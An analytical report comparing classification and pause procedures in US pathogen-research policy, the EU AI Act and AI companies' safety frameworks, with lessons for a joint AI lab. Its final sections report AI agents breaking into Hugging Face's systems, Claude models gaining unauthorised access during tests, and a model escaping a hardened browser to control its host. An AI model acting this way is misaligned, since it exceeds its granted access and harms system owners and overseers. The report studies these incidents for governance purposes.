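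The best evidence for the scientists is that NIH's own reviewers had looked at particular tuberculosis studies and judged them safe. In its statement on X, the agency disputed only the reviewers' authority to decide, and did not claim that they had misjudged any of the studies. The scientists therefore have the better argument about whether those studies were safe.

The override may still be justified, because a government may reasonably want a second opinion before it clears a dangerous experiment. But if officials overrule experts because the experts lack authority, they need someone else who can decide soon.

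### What the pause stopped

By 24 July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, by Treatment Action Group's count. In a letter to the White House obtained by the journal Science, Memoli flagged another 172 for potential suspension. Suspending all of those too would bring the total to more than 210.

Judging by the override, the experts thought roughly a quarter of the suspensions were unnecessary ("nearly a dozen" studies out of a little over 40 awards). The true share of harmless projects could be higher, since the staff may also have listed some harmless projects out of caution, or lower, if the reviewers wrongly cleared some.

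The tuberculosis figures are hard to reconcile. If Memoli added about eleven tuberculosis studies and NIH suspended at least 22 tuberculosis awards, about half of the suspended awards were on the list for some other reason. Perhaps the staff thought these might be dangerous, which would weaken the claim that all of the work was plainly harmless. Or the Washington Post may have been working from an incomplete list, which is plausible because Treatment Action Group found more affected tuberculosis grants than earlier press reports had.

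In either case, the pause affected one field especially heavily. About half of the suspended awards concerned a single disease, and NIH had flagged more than half of those under a single entry in the definition, the one on resistance. People who study drug resistance have to work with resistant bacteria, so a broad entry on resistance covers much of their field.

AI safety research has the same problem. A halt on "training models that deceive people" would first stop the researchers who do this on a small scale to learn how to detect deception, and it might have little effect on a company that never set out to build a deceptive model. Before adopting a broad halt, a lab could check its register to see which teams each phrase in the halt would stop.

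According to Treatment Action Group, the suspensions also threatened jobs in ten states and delayed work on a disease that killed 1.3 million people in the previous year. The harm to health from those delays is hard to estimate, since basic research can take decades to produce a treatment. The benefits of the pause are even harder to measure, because nobody will ever know if it prevented a laboratory accident. Whether stopping everything was worthwhile depends on how often the experts would have cleared a dangerous project and how bad the consequences would have been, neither of which can be inferred from the number of suspended awards.

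### A temporary pause with no one to end it

The replacement policy was due by 2 September 2025, 120 days after the order. The government dated it 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, and released it eight days later. On the day of the release, NIH announced that all the research it had identified as potentially dangerous was still paused.

For the tuberculosis awards that NIH had suspended by 24 July 2025, this meant a wait of at least 369 days. NIH did not say in its announcement how many projects it had released in the meantime. Its use of "all" suggests few or none, although a project it had already cleared might no longer count as identified.

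The policy's release did not end the pause either, because NIH will lift it only after agencies have issued guidance on the policy and set up a new review body. Counting from the policy's date, the review body is due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November. The second date matches the mid-November start reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The guidance date is slightly uncertain because one section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, but NIH is using the shorter period.

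After that, the flagged projects still have to go through the new review, which should normally take no more than 90 days. If everything happens on time and a review begins on 17 November 2026, a decision on a tuberculosis award suspended by 24 July 2025 could come 571 days after that suspension date, nearly as long as the joint proposal on nerve agents took to come into force.

Under the stricter-rule default, no listed project could continue merely because officials were slow, which is what the default's supporters want. But for the first year nobody had the authority to rule on the disputed projects, and anyone who wanted the research to stop permanently had no reason to hurry. The temporary pause was therefore hard to distinguish from a ban, even for projects that the experts thought safe.

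Before a joint lab adopts such a default, it should appoint whoever will classify its activities. It also needs a deadline for rulings that neither side can exploit. If disputed work restarts automatically when the deadline passes, its supporters will try to delay the ruling, and if the work stays stopped indefinitely, its opponents will. One solution would be to require the council to vote on that activity at the deadline, using the same low threshold as any other halt. Members who wanted the work stopped could still stop it fairly easily, but they would have to vote to do so.

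### Who classifies now

The July 2026 policy replaces the single dispute over the list with a series of checks. For a new proposal, they work like this:

1. The scientist who leads the project decides whether it is dangerous or potentially dangerous and attests to this in writing. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application.
2. If the work may fall into either category, the scientist and a panel at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. The panel must have at least five experts with no conflict of interest.
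3. The funding agency checks the scientist's classification of every proposal that it is considering funding, and identifies any project that the scientist or institution should have flagged.
4. If the agency is considering a potentially dangerous project, the scientist and the panel prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation to the agency.

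Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, for research that responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

The policy has two restricted categories where the 2025 order had one:

| Category | Test | New proposal | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving a listed outcome, and could have significant negative societal consequences | No federal funding | Scientist stops at once and reports within 24 hours |
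| Potentially dangerous | Could potentially produce a listed outcome, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Funding only after the review body's recommendation | Scientist stops, analyses the risks with the panel and informs the agency |
| Neither | Fails one or both parts of the test | Normal funding rules | Continues, but the scientist keeps checking |

Under the policy, an outcome counts as potential only if experts in the field generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The order's definition had no such minimum. A minimum might have let the staff who compiled the 2025 list leave out some remote possibilities.

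It wouldn't help the lab that studies resistant tuberculosis, since its experiment is almost certain to produce resistant bacteria. That lab would have to rely on the other condition, which the policy now explains. For example, an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and the wider health system would be a significant negative societal consequence. An ordinary tuberculosis experiment seems unlikely to have such a consequence, though the definition is broad enough for a cautious reviewer to disagree.

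The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", so deciding which work is prohibited and which is reviewable still takes judgement. A footnote makes this harder by advising reviewers to weigh the potential benefits of research on medical countermeasures against the potential harm. Two equally risky experiments could then fall into different categories because one is more useful. The equivalent in a joint lab would be arguing that internal use of a model isn't deployment because it is valuable. Members might then never hold the deployment vote, where they are supposed to weigh the benefits.

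### The incentive to flag too much

A scientist who wrongly denies that a project is dangerous or potentially dangerous could lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years. The government may also treat the violation as the whole institution's. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm analysis published on Mondaq, adds that false certifications could create liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain government money through false statements. The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of each year's negative declarations.

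The policy has no corresponding penalty for flagging harmless work. Flagging still brings the scientist more paperwork and perhaps months of delay, but a university that could lose its other grants will probably prefer to delay one project. If many universities reason this way, the single review body will receive many harmless projects and may struggle to finish within 90 days, a limit that applies only "to the extent practicable". A joint lab could discourage needless flagging by auditing some of the activities its staff flag, as well as some they don't.

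The policy also drops the earlier lists of particular pathogens. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, who favours tight restrictions, welcomes the case-by-case review of grey areas because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do. The Navalny poisoning supports his argument, since the nerve agent used was unlisted. But scientists can no longer look up whether their work needs review, the way a chemical plant's manager can. According to CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to infectious diseases.

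### What a researcher can do about a ruling

The policy gives researchers no right to appeal a funding agency's decision that a project is potentially dangerous, or the review body's decision that it is prohibited. The agencies' guidance could add a right to appeal, as could the review body's procedures, which it still has to write.

A researcher can also change the experiment to keep it out of the prohibited category. The plan to reduce risks must include any modifications needed to do this, such as using a weakened strain or dropping a step. This could resolve many disputes faster than an appeal. A joint lab could similarly let a team remove the disputed part of an activity and continue with the rest. Changing the work doesn't help when the disputed part is its whole purpose.

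A scientist who comes to think that an ongoing project "may" be dangerous must halt it immediately, and the work stays stopped until the classification is settled. Some AI companies have adopted a comparable rule for models whose dangers they can't rule out. The rule is probably right for the most serious cases in pathogen research, because an escaped virus can't be recalled. But if it covers many projects whose danger is uncertain, with one review body and no appeal, it could repeat the delays of 2025.

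The "independent third-party review body" is also less independent than its name suggests. Federal funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body is separate from the scientists who apply. This should prevent a repeat of 2016, when NIH ruled on one of its own grants, but it may offer less protection against political pressure from the government as a whole.

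The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which will give outsiders some evidence of how well this works. If it clears most of the projects that NIH paused in 2025, the staff who shortened the list will have been largely right about the science, but if it rejects many of them, the leadership's caution will look much more justified than it does now.

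## The EU AI Act: self-classification, presumption and review

The European Union's AI Act lets companies classify many of their own products first, much as the American pathogen policy does with scientists, but it is more lenient about honest mistakes. But an AI model above a certain size counts as risky until its developer persuades the European Commission that it isn't.

The two procedures are useful because they are part of the same law but take opposite approaches to who classifies first. Neither involves a vote, so they provide no evidence about voting thresholds.

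### A company judges its own product

The Act puts demanding requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Annex III lists one group of these systems, covering sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

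A listed system can still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and also meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review
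- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the list

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically.

Suppose a firm sells software to recruiters. If the software only converts CVs into a standard format, it performs a narrow procedural task. If it scores applicants by how well they would probably do the job, it profiles them and is high-risk. Software that highlights the qualifications an employer asked for is harder to classify. The firm will call this preparatory work, but a busy recruiter may read only the CVs with highlights.

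The firm decides first, and the procedure runs like this:

1. Before selling the software, the firm writes down why it isn't high-risk (Article 6(4)).
2. It registers itself and the software in an EU database (Article 49(2)).
3. It starts selling. No authority has to approve.
4. If a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, has sufficient reason to disagree, it evaluates the software (Article 80).
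5. If the authority finds that the software is high-risk, it orders the firm to comply by a certain date. A firm that fails to do so faces a fine, and the authority can restrict or ban the product.
6. If the authority establishes that the firm misclassified the software in order to avoid the requirements, the firm faces a fine for that too.

The software normally stays on sale until step 5. The activity continues under the lenient rule while officials check the classification, as with declarations under the chemical weapons treaty.

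### A shorter register and later dates

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change Article 6(3) or (4), Article 49 or Article 80.

The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty for companies that use the exemption. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept it because they considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they removed from the form the short summary of the company's reasons for considering the system not high-risk and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The entry still names the company and the system, describes the intended purpose, and identifies which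 of the four conditions the company relies on.

A rejected job applicant could therefore learn that the recruitment software counts as "preparatory", but not why. Authorities can still ask a company for its full assessment, but they will find it harder to decide which companies to ask, because strong and weak claims now look much the same in the database. A joint lab should keep the reasons in its register, since the other member governments would be the main readers and would have little to challenge without those reasons.

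The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 6 but not the articles on registration and review, which took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. This probably makes no practical difference, because a company can't use an exemption that doesn't apply yet, so it has nothing to register until December 2027.

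Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also protects later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm with a doubtful recruitment tool therefore has good reason to sell one copy in November 2027. A joint lab that adds a category to its register would create a similar incentive to start work early, unless the category also covers work already under way.

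It is also unclear how authorities will interpret the four conditions. Under Article 80, they must apply the Commission's guidelines on classification, which the Act required by February 2026. In July, the law firm Paul, Weiss described the guidelines as still in draft.

### What a wrong answer costs

The Act treats deliberate misclassification more harshly than honest misclassification, so a company that is genuinely unsure risks little by choosing the lenient category.

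Let c be the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements, p the chance that an authority overrules the company, and F the fine for deliberate misclassification. A company that classifies its system as high-risk pays c. One that classifies it as exempt pays, on average:

p × (c + F)

If the company made an honest mistake and complies when told to, F is zero. The average cost is then p × c, which is less than c unless the company is certain to be overruled. At worst, the company complies later instead of at the start.

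The fine matters only for a company that knows its system is high-risk. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the recruitment firm has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. If compliance would cost €200,000 and the firm would still have to comply after being fined, getting caught would cost it up to €800,000. The threat of a fine then deters the firm only if the chance that an authority catches it and proves intent exceeds 200,000 ÷ 800,000, or 25%. That seems high for a regulator that has to watch a whole market.

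The formula leaves out disruption to the business. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. He also expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. If he is right, a company whose customers depend on a product every day has more reason to be careful than the formula implies.

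Companies will probably flag too little under the AI Act, because authorities may carry out checks but have no quota to meet. In American pathogen research, by contrast, heavy penalties will probably make universities flag too much.

People inside a company may be the best source of information about wrong labels. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, has an anonymous channel for employees and contractors of the companies it oversees. The Office's public complaints tool requires complainants to identify themselves and doesn't accept complaints about the obligations for general-purpose models. A lab could set up a similar anonymous channel, because an engineer would know if a "research" project had become the tool everyone used.

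The AI Office now also supervises, in place of national authorities, many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying AI model. If a national authority suspects a problem with one of these systems, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and any investigation would come after that.

### A presumption for the largest models

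General-purpose AI models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Article 51 creates a stricter class for models "with systemic risk", mainly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but the developer can estimate it before training starts. A draft US–China agreement relies on compute thresholds too.

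The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the procedure works. They don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its use of compute.

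The provider may argue for an exemption in its notice, but it has to supply the evidence. It can argue that the model won't have the capabilities of the most advanced models. In principle, it can also argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept safeguards such as filters as a reason, because it is the stricter class that obliges the provider to maintain them.

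A joint lab could likewise refuse to accept careful monitoring as a reason for classifying the coding model's internal use as research.

### One model, from plan to decision

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 20% over the threshold of 10^25. If the company finishes its estimate on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, reporting the figure and how it calculated it.

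The company also argues that its model won't be among the most capable. The leading models score about 90% on a set of difficult tests, and the company forecasts 60% for its own, based on the results of smaller models it trained in the same way. It adds details of the model's design and training data, as the guidelines strongly advise.

The main training run takes 100 days at a steady pace, so the total passes 10^25 on about day 83. Under the guidelines, the obligations for models with systemic risk apply as soon as a model meets the condition, and contesting the classification doesn't suspend them. If the Commission hasn't answered by day 83, the company must comply while it waits.

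The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. It considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and any other evidence of capability. The company's arguments must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so raising a doubt is not enough. Here the excess is small and the gap in scores is 30 points, so the Commission should probably accept the argument if the forecast is well supported. If the company had forecast 85%, or had offered no evidence for its 60%, the Commission would probably reject the argument. It would first have to send the company a draft of the rejection and let it respond.

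If the acceptance arrives on day 150, the obligations end that day, having applied for 67 days. A rejection would have confirmed that they had applied since day 83 and would continue.

If further training raises the score to 85%, however, the company must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its acceptance. Renaming the improved version wouldn't avoid this, because the guidelines treat everything the same company develops from one main training run as a single model. A joint lab could use the same definition to decide what a halt covers.

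Neither the Act nor the guidelines sets a deadline for the Commission's decision. The lack of a deadline matters less here than it did for the paused pathogen projects, because the company may keep training the model, and may sell it, while it waits. Following the stricter rule in the meantime takes money and staff time.

The dispute over internal use also arises under the Act. Article 2(8), as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. But the guidelines require notice before the main training run and treat the model's life as starting with that run. A company that used a powerful model only to write code for its successor could argue that its obligations had never begun. The Commission could cite a recital in the Act's preamble, which states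 that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and only the Court could settle the point.

### Designation and the scientific panel

A model trained with less compute than the threshold can still be dangerous, so the Commission may itself place such a model in the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include test results, the size of the training data and the number of users.

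When the obligations start depends on why the Commission stepped in. If the model was below the threshold, they start when the Commission informs the company. If the company should have notified the Commission and didn't, they apply from the day the model met the condition, and the company may be fined. So a company gains no legal advantage by failing to notify, and one that had no duty to notify isn't in breach for the earlier period.

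A panel of outside experts can prompt a designation. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter class. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission has appointed 60 members for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel had met once by the time enforcement began in August 2026, the paper reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

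The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states, but it doesn't have to. The alert alone changes nothing for the model. The panel needs the Commission's help to get documents from a company. So the experts can raise a dispute, but the Commission, which appointed them, controls their access to evidence and the result.

An alert still has some value, because an official who ignores a reasoned warning from independent experts may be blamed if something later goes wrong. A joint lab could give alerts more force by applying the stricter rule from when its experts issue an alert until someone decides whether to uphold it. It should then require several experts to support each alert, since a single expert, or the government that nominated them, could otherwise stop work at will.

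### Asking again after six months

A company must wait at least six months after the Commission designates its model before it can ask for a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the model in the stricter class, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

The waiting period applies only to companies that want the lenient rule. The Commission can designate a model at any time, including one that it exempted earlier. A joint lab could copy this arrangement to prevent a member from reopening the same classification at every meeting until the others gave in. Six months may be too long, though, because a lab could train several models in that time. It might be better to allow a new request after three months, or sooner if tests produced important new evidence.

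The guidelines provide this kind of reassessment only for designated models, not for a company whose model exceeded the compute line and whose arguments failed. This is awkward because the standard for "the most advanced models" changes over time. A model near the top in 2026 may be far behind by 2028, and its provider would then have a better case than many designated companies. The Commission can raise the compute line, which would help all such companies at once, but a right to ask again would be more precise.

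### No known cases yet

No rebuttal, designation or panel alert appears to have become public by December 2026. Some may exist unpublished, since a company's notice can contain trade secrets that the European Commission has to protect. The Commission has a channel for providers to submit notices and requests for reassessment.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine their providers only from 2 August 2026. For a year, the presumption therefore depended largely on companies' willingness to follow it. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, and the other,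 sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data, but neither seems to have been about classification.

Companies may also be reluctant to use the rebuttal. To succeed, a company has to convince a regulator that its new model isn't especially capable, which creates a record that contradicts what its sales team tells customers. Companies that already test their models thoroughly may find it easier to meet the extra obligations than to make this argument.

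### When the party with most to gain goes first

| | System on the high-risk list | Model over the compute line |
|---|---|---|
| First classification | By the company | By the Act's presumption |
| Who must make the case for a change | The authority | The company |
| Rule during a dispute | Lenient | Strict |
| Deadline for a ruling | None | None |
| Result if nobody acts | Lenient rule stays | Strict rule stays |

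There is a good case for self-classification because companies know their own products best, and there are far too many AI systems for regulators to examine each one before it goes on sale. The main weakness is that overly lenient classifications are hard to detect. The recruitment firm won't report its own error, and the applicants it affects may not know that the software exists.

Under a presumption, most mistakes subject a company to rules that should not apply to it. The company has the evidence and the motive to complain, so the regulator doesn't have to find every error itself. This advantage disappears if the company can hide the fact that triggers the presumption, and providers estimate their own compute. But an authority can check a compute estimate against electricity bills and chip records more easily than it can check a claim that software is "preparatory".

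The register of exempt systems has a further gap, because a company must use it only if it accepts that its system is on the high-risk list but claims the exemption. If the company decides that the system was never on the list, it registers nothing, and the authority has no entry to check. A lab could close this gap by requiring an entry for every project above a certain size, whatever category its staff think it belongs in.

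In the dispute over the coding model, the lab's managers would probably want to classify internal use as research. If they classify first, the engineers start work, and the smaller members have to discover the problem, gather evidence and find someone willing to overrule the managers. If the treaty instead presumed that a model is deployed once more than 20 staff use it in their daily work, the managers would have to justify an exemption, and if they failed, the use would need a deployment vote.

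Managers could respond by giving the model to 19 people. So the lab's technical body would also need a power like designation, to treat a smaller use as deployment when the effects were similar. A presumption would work less well for a halt that covered small safety experiments, because their size is a poor indicator of their danger. The lab could instead let researchers classify these experiments themselves, audit a random sample of the classifications, and require researchers to stop at once if the technical body disagreed with them.

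## AI companies: treating uncertain cases as dangerous

The EU presumes that a model is risky once its developer has used a fixed amount of compute to train it. Anthropic and OpenAI instead classify their models by what the models can do, and their tests often leave them unsure which class applies. In four prominent cases since May 2025, they applied the stricter rule while still unsure.

The companies made these decisions quickly, partly because each company decided alone and no other owner could object. The stricter rule also usually let the company go ahead if it added safeguards. A joint lab would have neither advantage, because its members would disagree and its stricter rule would be a vote that might fail.

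### Protections without a finding

Anthropic's main safety policy sets out levels of protection for its models. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under level 2. Level 3 adds stronger defences against people who try to steal a model's weights or get its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 without having established that the model needed it. The company said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. At the time, the policy assigned such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

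Anthropic's policy may have required this caution, though. As Anthropic describes it, a model needs the higher level if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic hasn't yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one. Read literally, the policy automatically requires level 3 for a model whose status is unknown.

Level 3 didn't delay the release by much, if at all, because Anthropic had prepared for it. The company explained in its longer report on the decision that it had started work on the protections when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them. The protections include more than 100 security controls and a set of classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers and block a narrow range of weapons information. If Anthropic later concludes that Opus 4 is below the threshold, it may remove them.

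A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached level 3 from one that it treated as if it had. The reader also wondered whether the provisional label meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. The distinction matters because a company may have other duties that begin only when it makes a formal finding. It could avoid those duties by applying the safeguards without ever making the finding.

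The managers of a joint lab could likewise give the coding model all the safeguards of a deployed model, call this a precaution, and let engineers use it for months without a deployment vote. The treaty should therefore specify that treating an activity as a deployment includes holding the vote.

### "High" as a precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model that reaches the lower of its two thresholds, "High", needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

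In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used the same reasoning in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cyberattacks. OpenAI released both with extra safeguards.

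One technical reason for this caution is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring the ability out. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a one-off test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each of its new models could be High. A rule that covers every new model would appeal to a lab whose members distrust each other, because it leaves them nothing to argue about. But it also treats a harmless model the same as a dangerous one, which in a joint lab could mean requiring a two-thirds vote for both.

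### Astra's 25 days

The Critical threshold was a harder test, because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches it until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

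On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evidence that was only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

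Work that met the requirements continued. If "cannot rule out" had counted as "Critical", OpenAI could have justified continuing it only by arguing that the new requirements were the missing standard for that level. That argument is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it. The framework's published list of security controls covers only the High level, and in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI was still promising an update on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

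OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after it first announced its doubts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended web browser and take control of the computer running it.

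In the same announcement, OpenAI cleared Astra for release. It judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch those. The framework doesn't set a figure for how much risk reduction is enough, so OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, made that judgement itself.

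The precaution was still useful, because OpenAI restricted Astra more than three weeks before it settled the model's rating. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls.

### Who decides inside OpenAI

The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to severe risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document on how it complies with new laws. The framework divides the work among three groups:

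- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model at all, the group makes the final determination.
- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendations and decides whether to release a model.
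- A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The advisory group therefore acts as a technical body, and its power to decide whether the framework covers unclear cases matters most for the coding model. The framework covers any model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an agent used only inside the company if the agent substantially extends what AI can do. The group judges whether a new coding agent meets that condition.

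The group isn't independent, however. The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't block a decision by delaying its advice. It's unclear what would happen if the group ruled that the framework covered an internal agent and the chief executive disagreed. Although the group's ruling on coverage is final, the chief executive has the final say on everything else and could presumably let the work proceed.

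Who prepares the evidence also matters. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the advisory group lost its main source of analysis shortly before it had to assess Astra.

The company has since added more checkpoints. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model goes through three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It needs a safety review to move from one to the next. Internal deployment means that employees use the model for practical work. It's now fairly clear that OpenAI would treat using the coding model to write real code as internal deployment, which needs its own review.

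The same post is vaguer about who conducts the review. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. In 2025 the group was supposed to review reports on every deployment the framework covered. If "may" makes the review optional, the group is now weaker, but this could just be loose wording.

For a joint lab, the three-stage design seems more useful than the division of power, because the leadership can appoint the experts, overrule them and rewrite the framework. A member government that expected to be in the minority would find that unacceptable.

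### Three halts and their boundaries

In the summer of 2026 both companies also had to decide what a halt covered. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that an outside partner had set up wrongly. OpenAI had a second incident on 20 September.

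Each company paused some of its training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The tasks take place in "environments", such as a simulated computer with a program to fix.

| | OpenAI, after July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models "intended for deployment" | Training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models |
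| What could continue | Training of models not meant for deployment | Work on less capable models | Training in lower-risk environments |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attack tests | A new monitor, and in some cases a manual review |
| How it ended | After two weeks, but later for the largest run | Apparently by 18 November | Mostly after several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |

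The companies drew all these boundaries themselves. An OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and the board can overrule the leadership, but nobody outside either company had a right to contest what a halt covered. The public learned of OpenAI's two-week pause only on 18 August. The US government had no formal role in the separate decision to delay Astra. OpenAI informed the government voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

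### Intended for deployment

The purpose of the training determined whether OpenAI's two-week pause applied. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called it a pause in "deployment-focused" training. OpenAI said it covered the latest models "intended for deployment", and two weeks later called it a pause in "certain frontier training".

These descriptions don't cover the same work. If OpenAI trained a very capable model only to help its own researchers, that would be frontier training, but the model might not be "intended for deployment", depending on whether internal use counts. A model's stated purpose is also easy to change. If a joint lab halted the training of models "intended for deployment", its managers could say that a model was for research, finish training it, and later decide to release it.

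OpenAI had good reasons not to worry about this, since it wasn't trying to evade its own pause, and it used other boundaries too. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the projects one by one and decided which could safely resume. It is easier for an engineer to check whether a project runs code than to check what its managers intend to do with the model.

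The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so a run's size did not determine when it could restart. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the new, more secure systems first. Giving these projects priority addresses a problem with broad halts, which stopped many tuberculosis studies in 2025. A joint lab could set a similar order in advance, although members would argue about which projects count as safety research.

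### "Defined broadly"

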